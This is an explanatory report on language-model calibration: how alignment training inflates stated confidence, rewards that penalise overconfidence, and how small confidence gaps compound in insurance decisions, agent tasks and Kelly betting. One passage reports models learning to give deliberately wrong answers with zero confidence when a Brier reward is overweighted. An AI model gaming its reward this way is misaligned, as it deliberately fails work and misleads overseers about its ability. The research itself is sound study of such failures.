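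- Candidate-aligned comparison has each model rate both models' answers, so that they judge the same material.

Yang and colleagues applied these three methods to eight pairs of open-weight models or settings, using five sets of questions and three ways of reading confidence, for a total of 120 comparisons. In 72% of them, at least one method reversed the ranking given by ordinary ECE. Reversals were much less common when the two models' accuracies were within ten points of each other.

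This weakens any claim that one model is more overconfident than another when the first is also worse at the task. It also weakens some of the good news, because larger models and those with reasoning switched on lost much of their apparent advantage in calibration. The LifeEval comparison holds up better than most because its reasoning and chat models had almost the same accuracy. So does the comparison between the two models on Humanity's Last Exam whose accuracies differed by a fraction of a point.

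Yang and colleagues still found overconfidence after the correction. On questions that both models got wrong, stated confidence was often close to 100%. Self-consistency, which measures how often a model repeats its first answer when asked the same question ten times, produced fewer extreme mistakes.

Matching models on accuracy can also mislead. Suppose one model always states 80% confidence and another always states 60%, and each is right that often, so both are perfectly calibrated. If an analyst reweights the first model's results to 60% accuracy, its confidence stays at 80% and it looks overconfident by 20 points. ACE is useful for comparing how two models express doubt, but an insurer that wants to know how many of the claims marked 95% are valid needs the raw figures.

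### Two ways for a gap to widen

The confidence gap can widen because confidence rises, which accuracy tests miss, or because accuracy falls, which they can catch on live cases.

The table below compares the claims assistant's storm season, when accuracy in the 95% band falls to 88%, with the relabelled claims and a hypothetical software upgrade.

| Situation | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
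|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| Storm season | 85% | 82.6% | +2.4 |
| Half the 70% claims marked 95% | 90% | 85% | +5 |
| Upgrade to a new model | 92% | 87% | +5 |

A sceptic can argue that the storm season is the ordinary case. A model whose weights don't change has no obvious reason to become surer of the same claims, but the claims change all the time. LifeEval suggests that confidence also falls when the work gets harder. Between the easiest and hardest margins, the real probability of success fell by 82 points and stated confidence fell by 46, so the gap grew less than it would have if confidence had stayed the same.

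The upgrade is harder to dismiss. Accuracy rises, so the insurer's reports show an improvement, while the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from zero to five points. Customers replace their models often, and live accuracy is most likely to falsely reassure them when they do. Comparing confidence with outcomes once after each upgrade would reveal the problem, and this is much less work than watching for a slow drift over years.

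### When ranking is enough

Many systems use confidence only to decide which answers to pass to a person or a stronger model. If the insurer's staff have time to check 20% of claims, the software can send them the 20% with the lowest confidence. Only the order of the confidence scores affects which claims are checked, so it doesn't matter whether the assistant gives the rest a score of 95% or 85%.

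*Chinese Decision* (2026) introduces three models, of which the largest, with 4 billion parameters, had the highest expected calibration error but was the best at deferring. When each model skipped the 20% of hard decisions in which it had the least confidence, the largest was right on 94.7% of the rest and the smallest on 92.5%. A customer who chose by calibration error would have passed over the model that deferred best.

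A study of automated grading, *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), also found that ranking right scores above wrong ones by confidence mattered most. In each system, a small model scored students' work and passed the doubtful cases to a larger one. Claude Haiku's confidence ranked its scores well (an AUROC of 0.857), and its combined system lost no detectable quality. Gemini Lite stated only three confidence levels, all near 100%. Its AUROC was 0.678, and its combined system lost the most quality.

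If the confidence scores themselves matter, they can be easy to correct. One common method, isotonic regression, uses answers with known outcomes to fit a curve from stated confidence to actual accuracy, constrained only to never go down. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) applies it to answers from a system of several cooperating models, whose stated confidence averaged 79.0% while their accuracy was 51.8%. On answers held back from the fitting, the correction cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 27.8% to 0.8%. *UCCI* (2026) uses the same method to decide when a cheap model should hand a query to an expensive one, and includes a proof of when a threshold on the corrected probability gives the lowest cost.

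The correction left the AUROC at 0.72 because it kept the answers in essentially the same order, as *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes many such methods do. After the correction, only 14% of the cooperating system's answers still had a confidence of 70% or more, and 91% of those were right. An operator who required at least 70% confidence would need another way to handle the other 86%.

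Ranking verdicts by confidence can work well overall and still miss the worst mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tests Jev Choice, a cheap model that marks work against a rubric and passes uncertain cases to a second judge. On most tasks, its errors were more common among its less confident verdicts. But the errors that judges shared were most frequent in its highest confidence band, where the system keeps verdicts without a second check, though a check by a similar model might not have helped much.

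A threshold also has to keep working when the setting changes. An insurer that always sends staff a fixed share of claims doesn't need calibration, but it can't control how many bad approvals go through when claims get harder. If it sets a fixed confidence level instead, "95%" has to mean the same thing in a new region or season. With a badly calibrated model, the insurer would probably have to collect new outcomes and set the level again, so recalibration is easy only if those outcomes are easy to get.

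### Tests that already penalise wrong answers

Finally, some prominent tests no longer measure accuracy alone. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the knowledge benchmark of that name, which they built at Artificial Analysis. It tells models to answer only if they are confident and that not answering is better than being wrong. The main score is

100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

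Wrong answers lose one point, while partly correct answers and refusals score zero. Leaving partial answers aside, guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8.

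Scores have risen a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first at 54 as of November 2026, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. But the change of questions can't explain the rise, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

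The penalty for wrong answers puts Gemini 4 Carbon ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, which has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Claude Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right and refused or partially answered the rest. Together with its net score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions, nine points below Claude Fable 5.1, and wrong on about 5%.

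In an earlier result, the penalty for wrong answers cancelled out the gain from extra guesses. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 set an accuracy record of 67.2% on the old version of the test, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. It gave about two more right answers and two more wrong ones per hundred questions, so its main score didn't improve.

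Someone who thinks developers mostly chase headline numbers could object that Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index rewards guessing. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of that index and avoiding hallucinations only 5%. But the hallucination rate is calculated over fewer questions than accuracy is, so each wrong answer changes it more. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, turning one refusal per hundred questions into a right answer would add about 0.09 points to the index, and turning it into a wrong one would subtract about 0.12. Guessing would raise the model's score only if it had more than a 58% chance of being right.

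So at least one widely used index discourages wild guessing. But AA-Omniscience's threshold of about 50% is too low to reveal the insurer's gap between 92% and 95%.

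## Whether alignment training raises confidence without raising accuracy

According to the accumulation claim, alignment training causes the confidence gap. Testing this requires measuring both confidence and accuracy in the same model before and after training, because accuracy tests would miss the gap only if it appeared while accuracy held steady or rose.

### Why honest probabilities pay in pretraining but not afterwards

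In pretraining, the loss on each token is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of passage the next word is "approved" 70% of the time and "rejected" 30% of the time. A model that gives "approved" a probability of q has an average loss of

−0.7 ln(q) − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The average loss is 0.69 at q = 50%, 0.61 at 70% and 1.39 at 99%, so the best answer is the true frequency, 70%. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the general point in *Know When You're Wrong* that minimising this loss means matching the frequencies in the data. The match carries over to later questions only if they resemble the training text.

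A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one works differently. Like an accuracy score, it is the same whether the model states 51% confidence or 99%. Token probabilities do affect the reward, because they determine which answer the model gives. Suppose that on some type of question answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model has no way to tell the cases apart. If it gives A with probability q, it earns on average

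0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This keeps rising until q reaches 100%. At q = 60%, the model is right 52% of the time, and the mean probability it assigns to the answers it draws is also 52%, so it is calibrated. At q = 100%, it is right 60% of the time but assigns 100% probability to every answer it draws. Training has raised sampled accuracy by eight points and created a 40-point gap between confidence and accuracy. A benchmark that always takes the top answer would show 60% accuracy in both cases.

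Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a related proof for RLVR in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. The reward reaches its maximum when a model puts all its probability on one correct response. That certainty is justified on the training question, but it carries over to similar questions, where the response may be wrong. The claim that every optimal solution has this form is slightly too strong, because a model that spread its probability over several correct responses would earn the same reward. The proof also assumes that the developer adds no term to reward variety.

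### The push from human preferences

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier work by Leng and colleagues, which found that the reward models used in RLHF to predict human preferences often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. This raises stated confidence more directly than RLVR does, because a reward for correctness alone doesn't constrain how confident the model says it is.

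Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Its loss for each pair is

−ln σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The margin m measures how far training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The push to widen it is proportional to σ(−βm), where β is a constant. This factor is 0.5 at the start and falls to 0.018 when βm reaches 4, but it never reaches zero. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Paradox* that margins therefore grow without limit, even on pairs about facts the model never learned.

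How much this matters depends on how long the training runs. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, with ordinary DPO and with a version that capped the margin. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers given a probability of at least 95%, on 22,267 factual questions. After one pass through the training data, the ordinary model made 1,630 confident errors and the capped one made 1,591. After eight passes, the counts were 2,409 and 1,559. The ordinary model's accuracy had also fallen by then, from 47.6% to 43.8%, so a developer running an accuracy test would have seen a warning sign.

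### Base models against their aligned versions

The best-known early evidence is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely tracked its accuracy before post-training but not afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite the report for the finding that post-training harms calibration even when accuracy improves. Zhu, Xu and colleagues followed calibration through pretraining and alignment in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023). Later researchers credit them with identifying instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of worse calibration.

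The effect is large in newer open models. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested seven models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. The base versions had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 2% and 7%, and the aligned versions between 33% and 66%. Accuracy rose in three models and fell in four, by no more than three points either way. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while its ECE rose from 4% to 48%. At 47.8% accuracy, a model can be overconfident by at most about 52 points, so it must have been close to certain on most questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Gemma models' mean confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

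An accuracy test would have missed almost all of this, but four of the seven models did become slightly less accurate. The cleanest support for the claim therefore comes from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, whose six models all became more accurate. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, an older and easier exam. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points, and ECE rose in every model. Qwen3-30B's accuracy rose by less than a point, to 82.1%, while its ECE rose from 4.0% to 11.3%.

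Their ECE is unusual because it covers the probabilities of all four options, not only the one the model chose. Those probabilities add up to about 100% and one option in four is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both about 25%, before and after training. The extra calibration error after training comes from probabilities that are too high for the options the model favours and too low for the rest.

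Both studies measured confidence from token probabilities, but an insurer whose software reads the confidence a model states needs different evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The aligned versions were again worse calibrated than the base versions. But the base versions were already poorly calibrated, with ECEs between 17% and 52%, and alignment training can't explain that part of the error.

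### The chat format and the model's own answers

Some of the overconfidence comes from the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's words from the assistant's. In the MMLU experiment, adding the template to an instruction-tuned model raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by another 2.7, so most of the increase in ECE came from the training itself.

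Huang and colleagues also attribute most of the effect to training, but judging by their own counts, the chat template seems to play a larger role. LLaMA-3-8B made 18 confident errors as a base model and 637 as an aligned model with the template. The aligned model made only 108 without the template, so the template accounted for most of the increase. Mistral-7B made 63 as a base model, 1,630 as an aligned model with the template and 864 without it, which is nearer to an even split between training and template. Developers therefore have to measure calibration in the format that customers will use.

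The template also marks whether an answer comes from the model or the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each answer option both as the assistant's own reply and as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 points when they read the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when the model chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". The answers were identical in both conditions, so accuracy can't explain any of the difference in confidence.

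An insurer's software could use this by pasting the assistant's verdict into a new message, as though a clerk had written it, and asking how likely it is to be right. In the experiment, this kind of reframing cut the ECE by between 10 and 26 points on average, without any retraining. It doesn't settle where the bias came from, because base models have no conversational turns and so can't provide a comparison from before alignment training.

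### Which stage does the damage

Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training, starting from Llama 3.1 8B. Huang and colleagues ran all four copies on their 22,267 questions. The middle columns show answers the model gave a probability of at least 95%, as a share of all questions, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Accuracy of confident answers |
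|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.28% | 96% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.16% | 92% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 88% |
| After RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 87% |

If an insurer had set a 95% confidence threshold using the base model, the answers that passed would have been as accurate as it expected. With the finished model, four times as many answers would have passed, and about one in seven of those would have been wrong. After supervised fine-tuning alone, answers above the threshold were right 92% of the time, the same rate as for the claims assistant.

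It is unclear whether an accuracy test would have missed this, because the study's accuracy results are contradictory. In the main results, aligned models are less accurate than their base versions in all five families, with Mistral-7B falling from 52.3% to 41.6%. In an appendix breakdown, the aligned models are more accurate, with Mistral-7B rising from 28.5% to 38.2% on one question set and from 45.1% to 59.6% on the other. The growth in confident errors is probably real, because it fits the other studies well, but other researchers need to check the exact figures.

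Two studies from March 2026 examined reinforcement learning more closely, and their numbers are less alarming than their summaries. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, which samples several responses to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Accuracy across five maths benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities fell from 31.1% to 24.8%. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, mean confidence rose by about ten points during training, while accuracy rose by 15.

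Ma and colleagues nonetheless describe the result as a loss of calibration, because a measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.2%. By their printed formula, this measure can't be larger than the ECE, since it adds up only some of the same terms, yet 36.2% is well above the ECE of 24.8%. They may have averaged over the overconfident bins alone. If so, the answers in those bins became more overconfident while the model as a whole became better calibrated. For stated confidence, even this measure fell.

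Discrimination got worse. The AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749 for token probabilities and from 0.609 to 0.532 for stated confidence, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. An accuracy score that rose by eleven points would not have shown this decline, and moving a threshold can't fix it.

Xie and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same data, again starting from a Qwen3 model. These are averages over seven tasks:

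| Version of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 16.3% | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 3.4% | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 13.5% | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7% | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues state in their abstract that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence. Both did badly compared with supervised fine-tuning. Compared with the starting model, however, only DPO's AUROC got worse, and ECE fell under all three methods. They attribute the lower ECE under GRPO to the rise in accuracy, and think the underlying problem remained.

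Neither March study began with a base model. Qwen3 had already been through reinforcement learning, so most of the overconfidence may have developed before the experiments started. That would make the studies' results consistent with the large jumps in overconfidence between base and aligned versions. When a model is already near 100% confidence, further training can raise its accuracy much more than its confidence.

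Confidence can also become more useful at one point in a response and less useful at another. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen2.5 model in different ways and measured how well each copy's token probabilities separated the maths problems it would solve from those it would fail. Before the reinforcement-learning copy began to reason, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.32, so it tended to be more confident about the problems it would fail. After it had finished, its confidence was the most useful of any copy's. Taking a vote among only the most confident tenth of its attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the accuracy of the copy trained on worked examples. The reinforcement-learning copy was also more accurate than the original model, which scored 46.2% by majority vote.

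### Supervised fine-tuning goes both ways

Xie and colleagues' reasoning implies that supervised fine-tuning should be safe, because it uses the same loss as pretraining. The evidence is mixed. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measures how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, across six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and maths) and twelve ways of computing confidence. After fine-tuning, the ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. Counting only statistically significant changes, it got worse in 43 and better in 47. The study is weak evidence for or against the claim, because it doesn't test whether answers given 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time, and its counts don't separate the cases where quality rose from those where it fell.

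Some of that even split may be an artefact. Several of the twelve scores measure uncertainty, which should fall as confidence rises. In the published results, these scores seem to mirror the others with the opposite sign. For one model's translations, for example, average token probability has a value of 0.209 and average token entropy has a value of −0.208. If nobody reversed the sign of the uncertainty scores, a single real improvement would count as an improvement on one score and a decline on another.

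Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts looks riskier. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Its accuracy on questions about them rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its accuracy fell by 13.9 points and the Brier score of its stated confidence worsened by 14.7 points out of 100. A company that tested only the new task would have seen only the improvement, but running a general benchmark as well would have exposed the damage, even without measuring confidence.

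Prashant and colleagues then took smaller training steps whenever the loss was high. The model learned the new facts almost as well (83.3%), and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points, but its Brier score still worsened by 9.1. This result is closer to the pattern in the accumulation claim, since accuracy nearly held while the confidence figures got worse. However, the experiment used the kind of fine-tuning a customer might do after buying a model, not alignment training.

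### Rewarding calibration during training

If a correctness reward ignores confidence, the obvious remedy is to add confidence to the reward. In 2025, Damani and colleagues at MIT proposed a method called RLCR, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains in detail. The model states a confidence q with each answer, and the reward is

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

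p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the expected score is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. That highest score rises with the chance of being right, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer that is right 60% of the time, the expected score is 0.36 if the model states 60% and 0.21 if it states 99%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that putting too much weight on the Brier term rewards a model for being wrong on purpose. If a developer doubles that weight, an honest model's average reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On such a question, the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, for a reward of zero. Tan and colleagues found that models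 learn to do this selectively on real datasets. Any weight up to 1 avoids the problem.

Tan and colleagues' results show that whether a reward is bounded doesn't decide whether it is safe. The double-weighted Brier reward is bounded and still rewards wrong answers, while one of their safe rewards has a logarithmic penalty with no lower limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead says RLCR is safe because the Brier score can't exceed 1, unlike the logarithmic penalty some researchers use.

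They also connect these rewards to the exam penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Averaging the penalties over a range of confidence thresholds produces a reward of this kind, and the weights determine which thresholds matter most. RLCR's reward is one example. Other weights penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and in experiments, models trained with them tended to lean toward underconfidence. An insurer that loses more from a bad approval than from an unnecessary check might want such a model.

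The cost in accuracy seems to be smaller than some researchers suggest. Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with plain GRPO and with a method of their own, DCPO. All three models in this table state their confidence, and the figures are averages over the five maths benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 57.4% | 37.2% |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 13.9% |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 12.8% |

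RLCR cut the ECE by more than half, and its average accuracy was about one point lower than GRPO's when both stated their confidence. GRPO's accuracy was 60.4% without stated confidence, about four points above RLCR's, but asking GRPO to state a confidence lowered its accuracy by three points. RLCR was more accurate than GRPO on three of the five benchmarks but seven points less accurate on the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems. On one set of programming problems, RLCR's accuracy was 26.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO.

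DCPO avoids the trade-off by training accuracy and confidence separately. The correctness reward adjusts only the reasoning and answer tokens, and the confidence reward adjusts only the tokens that state the confidence. Ma and colleagues argue that mixing the rewards creates a conflict, because when a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident in its right answers, a training step that lowers confidence also makes right answers less likely. DCPO also compares the stated confidence partly with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same question, which is a steadier target than whether a single answer is right.

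Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model tries, so a model that states 95% or more on every question never learns that 60% would have earned a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses this by first fine-tuning the model to use a wide range of confidence levels. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the model's written confidence with a readout that training can adjust directly, and reports that accuracy and calibration both improved in maths and programming. The Brier term may not be necessary, since removing it made little difference or helped slightly in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sets rewards across groups of questions.

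A developer can also repair a model after the damage. Supervised fine-tuning was the best of the three methods in the Qwen3-4B comparison, where it raised accuracy and cut the ECE to 3.4%. It also made confidence thresholds useful again. With the original model, raising the threshold for looking up extra information from 10% to 90% confidence increased the lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because so few answers had a confidence in between. After fine-tuning, the same change increased the rate from 2% to 84%. The gain may be smaller elsewhere, since the training data covered the same seven tasks as the test and included practice at judging answers.

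The easiest repair is to average the weights of the aligned model with those of its base version. Hu and colleagues found mixtures that were both more accurate and better calibrated than the aligned model. On GPQA, a mixture that gave 70% of the weight to the aligned Llama 3.1 8B was right 33.0% of the time, against 29.1% for the aligned model alone, and its ECE was 6.5% instead of 32.0%. This method requires access to both sets of weights, which rules out most commercial models, and toxicity rose as the base model's share increased. For developers still at the instruction-tuning stage, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing, which sets the training target for each token slightly below 100%, reduced calibration error in every combination tested, with little loss of accuracy.

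These methods work on gaps of tens of points, and the insurer's gap is three points. RLCR would lower the assistant's reward by 0.0009 per approval for stating 95% instead of 92%, the same as the difference in its Brier score. The reward does favor the accurate figure, but a difference that small could easily be lost in training noise.

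## How a small confidence gap adds up over many decisions

Training may leave a three-point confidence gap because so little reward depends on it. That gap can still be expensive for an insurer that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, and the cost depends on how the decisions combine.

### Adding up bad approvals

Suppose the claims assistant approves a million claims, each with a stated confidence of 95%, but is right only 92% of the time. The insurer expects 50,000 bad approvals and gets 80,000. The excess is the gap of 0.03 multiplied by the number of approvals.

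Luck also moves the count up and down. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the typical size of that variation (the standard deviation) is

√(N × 0.92 × 0.08)

| Approvals (N) | Excess bad approvals | Chance variation | Excess ÷ variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 27 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 271 | 111 |

Over a hundred approvals, the excess could easily be bad luck, so a statistical test needs enough checked cases to reveal the gap. Luck hardly matters over a million approvals, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of approvals while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number.

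Real mistakes often come in batches, though. If the assistant misreads one clause in a popular policy, it may misjudge every claim that depends on that clause. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of an average of N answers, each right with probability p, when their correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

p(1 − p) ÷ N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

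The paper applies this formula to several models answering one question, but it works equally well for one model judging many claims. With a correlation of only 0.01, the chance variation over a million approvals is about 27,000 instead of 271. The average excess is still 30,000, but chance could erase most of it in one year and nearly double it in another. An insurer that checked in a year when most of the excess disappeared might conclude that the stated 95% was accurate.

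### Costs around a threshold

If one bad approval cancels out nineteen good ones, the insurer breaks even when 95% of approvals are good. If only 92% are good, each approval loses, on average, 0.60 times what a good one earns. A million approvals that the insurer expected to break even would lose 600,000 times what one good approval earns. For every percentage point below 95%, the average loss per approval grows by 0.20 times what a good one earns.

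That example is close to the worst case, because every approval is exactly on the threshold. Suppose instead that the stated confidence of the approved claims is spread evenly between 95% and 100%, and is still three points too high. Claims marked 98% or more are really at least 95% likely to be valid, so it is right to approve them. Only those marked between 95% and 98% should have gone to staff. Approving them loses 0.30 each on average, and they make up three-fifths of the approvals, so the avoidable loss is 0.18 per claim, averaged over all approvals.

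Halving the gap to 1.5 points would halve both the share of misrouted claims and the average loss on each, so the avoidable loss would fall to a quarter, or 0.045 per approval. When confidence is spread out like this, the loss from wrong decisions shrinks with the square of the gap, which is a good reason not to worry much about very small gaps. That reason is weaker for a model that outputs the same few confidence values repeatedly, as the claims assistant does. If those values are at the threshold, the loss shrinks only in proportion to the gap.

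### Long chains of steps

When every step of a task has to go right, small errors multiply. Suppose a developer believes an agent is 99% reliable at each step, but it is really 97% reliable. The developer expects 61% of 50-step runs to succeed (0.99⁵⁰), but only 22% do (0.97⁵⁰).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning to work out how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

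number of steps = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 97% reliability, that length falls to about 23 steps. Sinha and colleagues see this as good news, since a small improvement in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible. But someone who aims for a 50% success rate and believes a 97% reliable agent is 99% reliable would plan tasks three times too long.

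The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Correcting mistakes makes a large difference. If a check repairs two-thirds of them, the error rate falls from 3% to 1% per step, and success over 50 steps returns to 61%. If it repairs 90%, success rises to 86%.

When errors cluster in a few runs, the formula can also underestimate how often runs succeed. Suppose an agent gets every step right in nine runs out of ten, but misunderstands the task in the tenth and gets only 70% of the steps right. Its average step accuracy is 97%, and 90% of its runs succeed.

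Sinha and colleagues found that some models' errors do cluster. In their experiment, the model received a word on each turn, looked up its number in a supplied dictionary and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct for 15 turns less than half the time. The researchers then edited the models' earlier answers. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

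These self-reinforcing mistakes can't reduce the chance of a perfect run, because they begin only after something has gone wrong. They do the most harm in tasks that could have survived a single mistake. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation didn't recover. In its own tests, inserting blocks of text harmed the model's updates to a running counter far more than the rest of its work at each step. One weak kind of step can therefore spoil a run even if the others are reliable.

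When Sinha and colleagues let models do many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Someone who assumed each step was certain to be right would be overconfident by 0.01 percentage points per step and by 20 points over the whole run. High accuracy limits the gap at each step, but even a small gap can matter in a long enough task. The experiment didn't measure the models' own confidence, so it is evidence about how errors build up, not about how well models foresee them.

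Instead of multiplying step reliabilities, an operator can ask the agent how likely the finished task is to be right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and customer-service tasks from τ-bench, and ran each task five times. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Claude models, though coding agents still tend to overestimate their success. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from flaws in τ-bench. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

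AI models can occasionally fail even at easy steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper dated November 24, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and under the strictest measure a model passes a group only if it gets every variant right on every repeat. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but passed only 85.8% of the groups on average. The best score was 92.4%, which *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

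These results also suggest that errors cluster. Even with only two tries per question, passing a group would take eight right answers. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass 78% of the groups, which is less than the real average. Pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so these results matter more to an insurer whose assistant reads photographs of damage than to one whose assistant reads only text. The exam probably makes failures look more common than they are on easy questions in general, because it consists of questions that at least one of five leading models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

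### When confidence sets the stake

In the examples so far, confidence affects whether to act. It can also affect how much to risk, in which case losses compound because each one leaves less money for the next decision. The standard model is Kelly betting, named after John Kelly, who worked out in 1956 what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each bet in a long series.

Suppose a bet at even odds wins with probability t, and the bettor stakes a fraction f of their money. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this repeated multiplication into addition, so the long-run growth rate per bet is

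t ln(1 + f) + (1 − t) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives t ÷ (1 + f) = (1 − t) ÷ (1 − f), so the best stake is f = 2t − 1. But the bettor doesn't know t, so they stake 2b − 1, where b is the probability they believe. The table shows the results when the true probability is 55%. The last column assumes that the bettor wins exactly 55 of 100 bets.

| Believed chance | Stake | Growth per bet | $100 after 100 bets |
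|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | +0.50% | $165 |
| 58% | 16% | +0.32% | $137 |
| 60% | 20% | −0.01% | $99 |
| 65% | 30% | −1.62% | $20 |

All four bettors pick the same side every time and are right equally often, so they get the same score on an accuracy test. A three-point confidence gap reduces growth by about a third, a five-point gap eliminates it, and a ten-point gap ruins the bettor.

The difference comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a believed probability b is from the true probability t:

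D(t‖b) = t ln(t ÷ b) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t) ÷ (1 − b))

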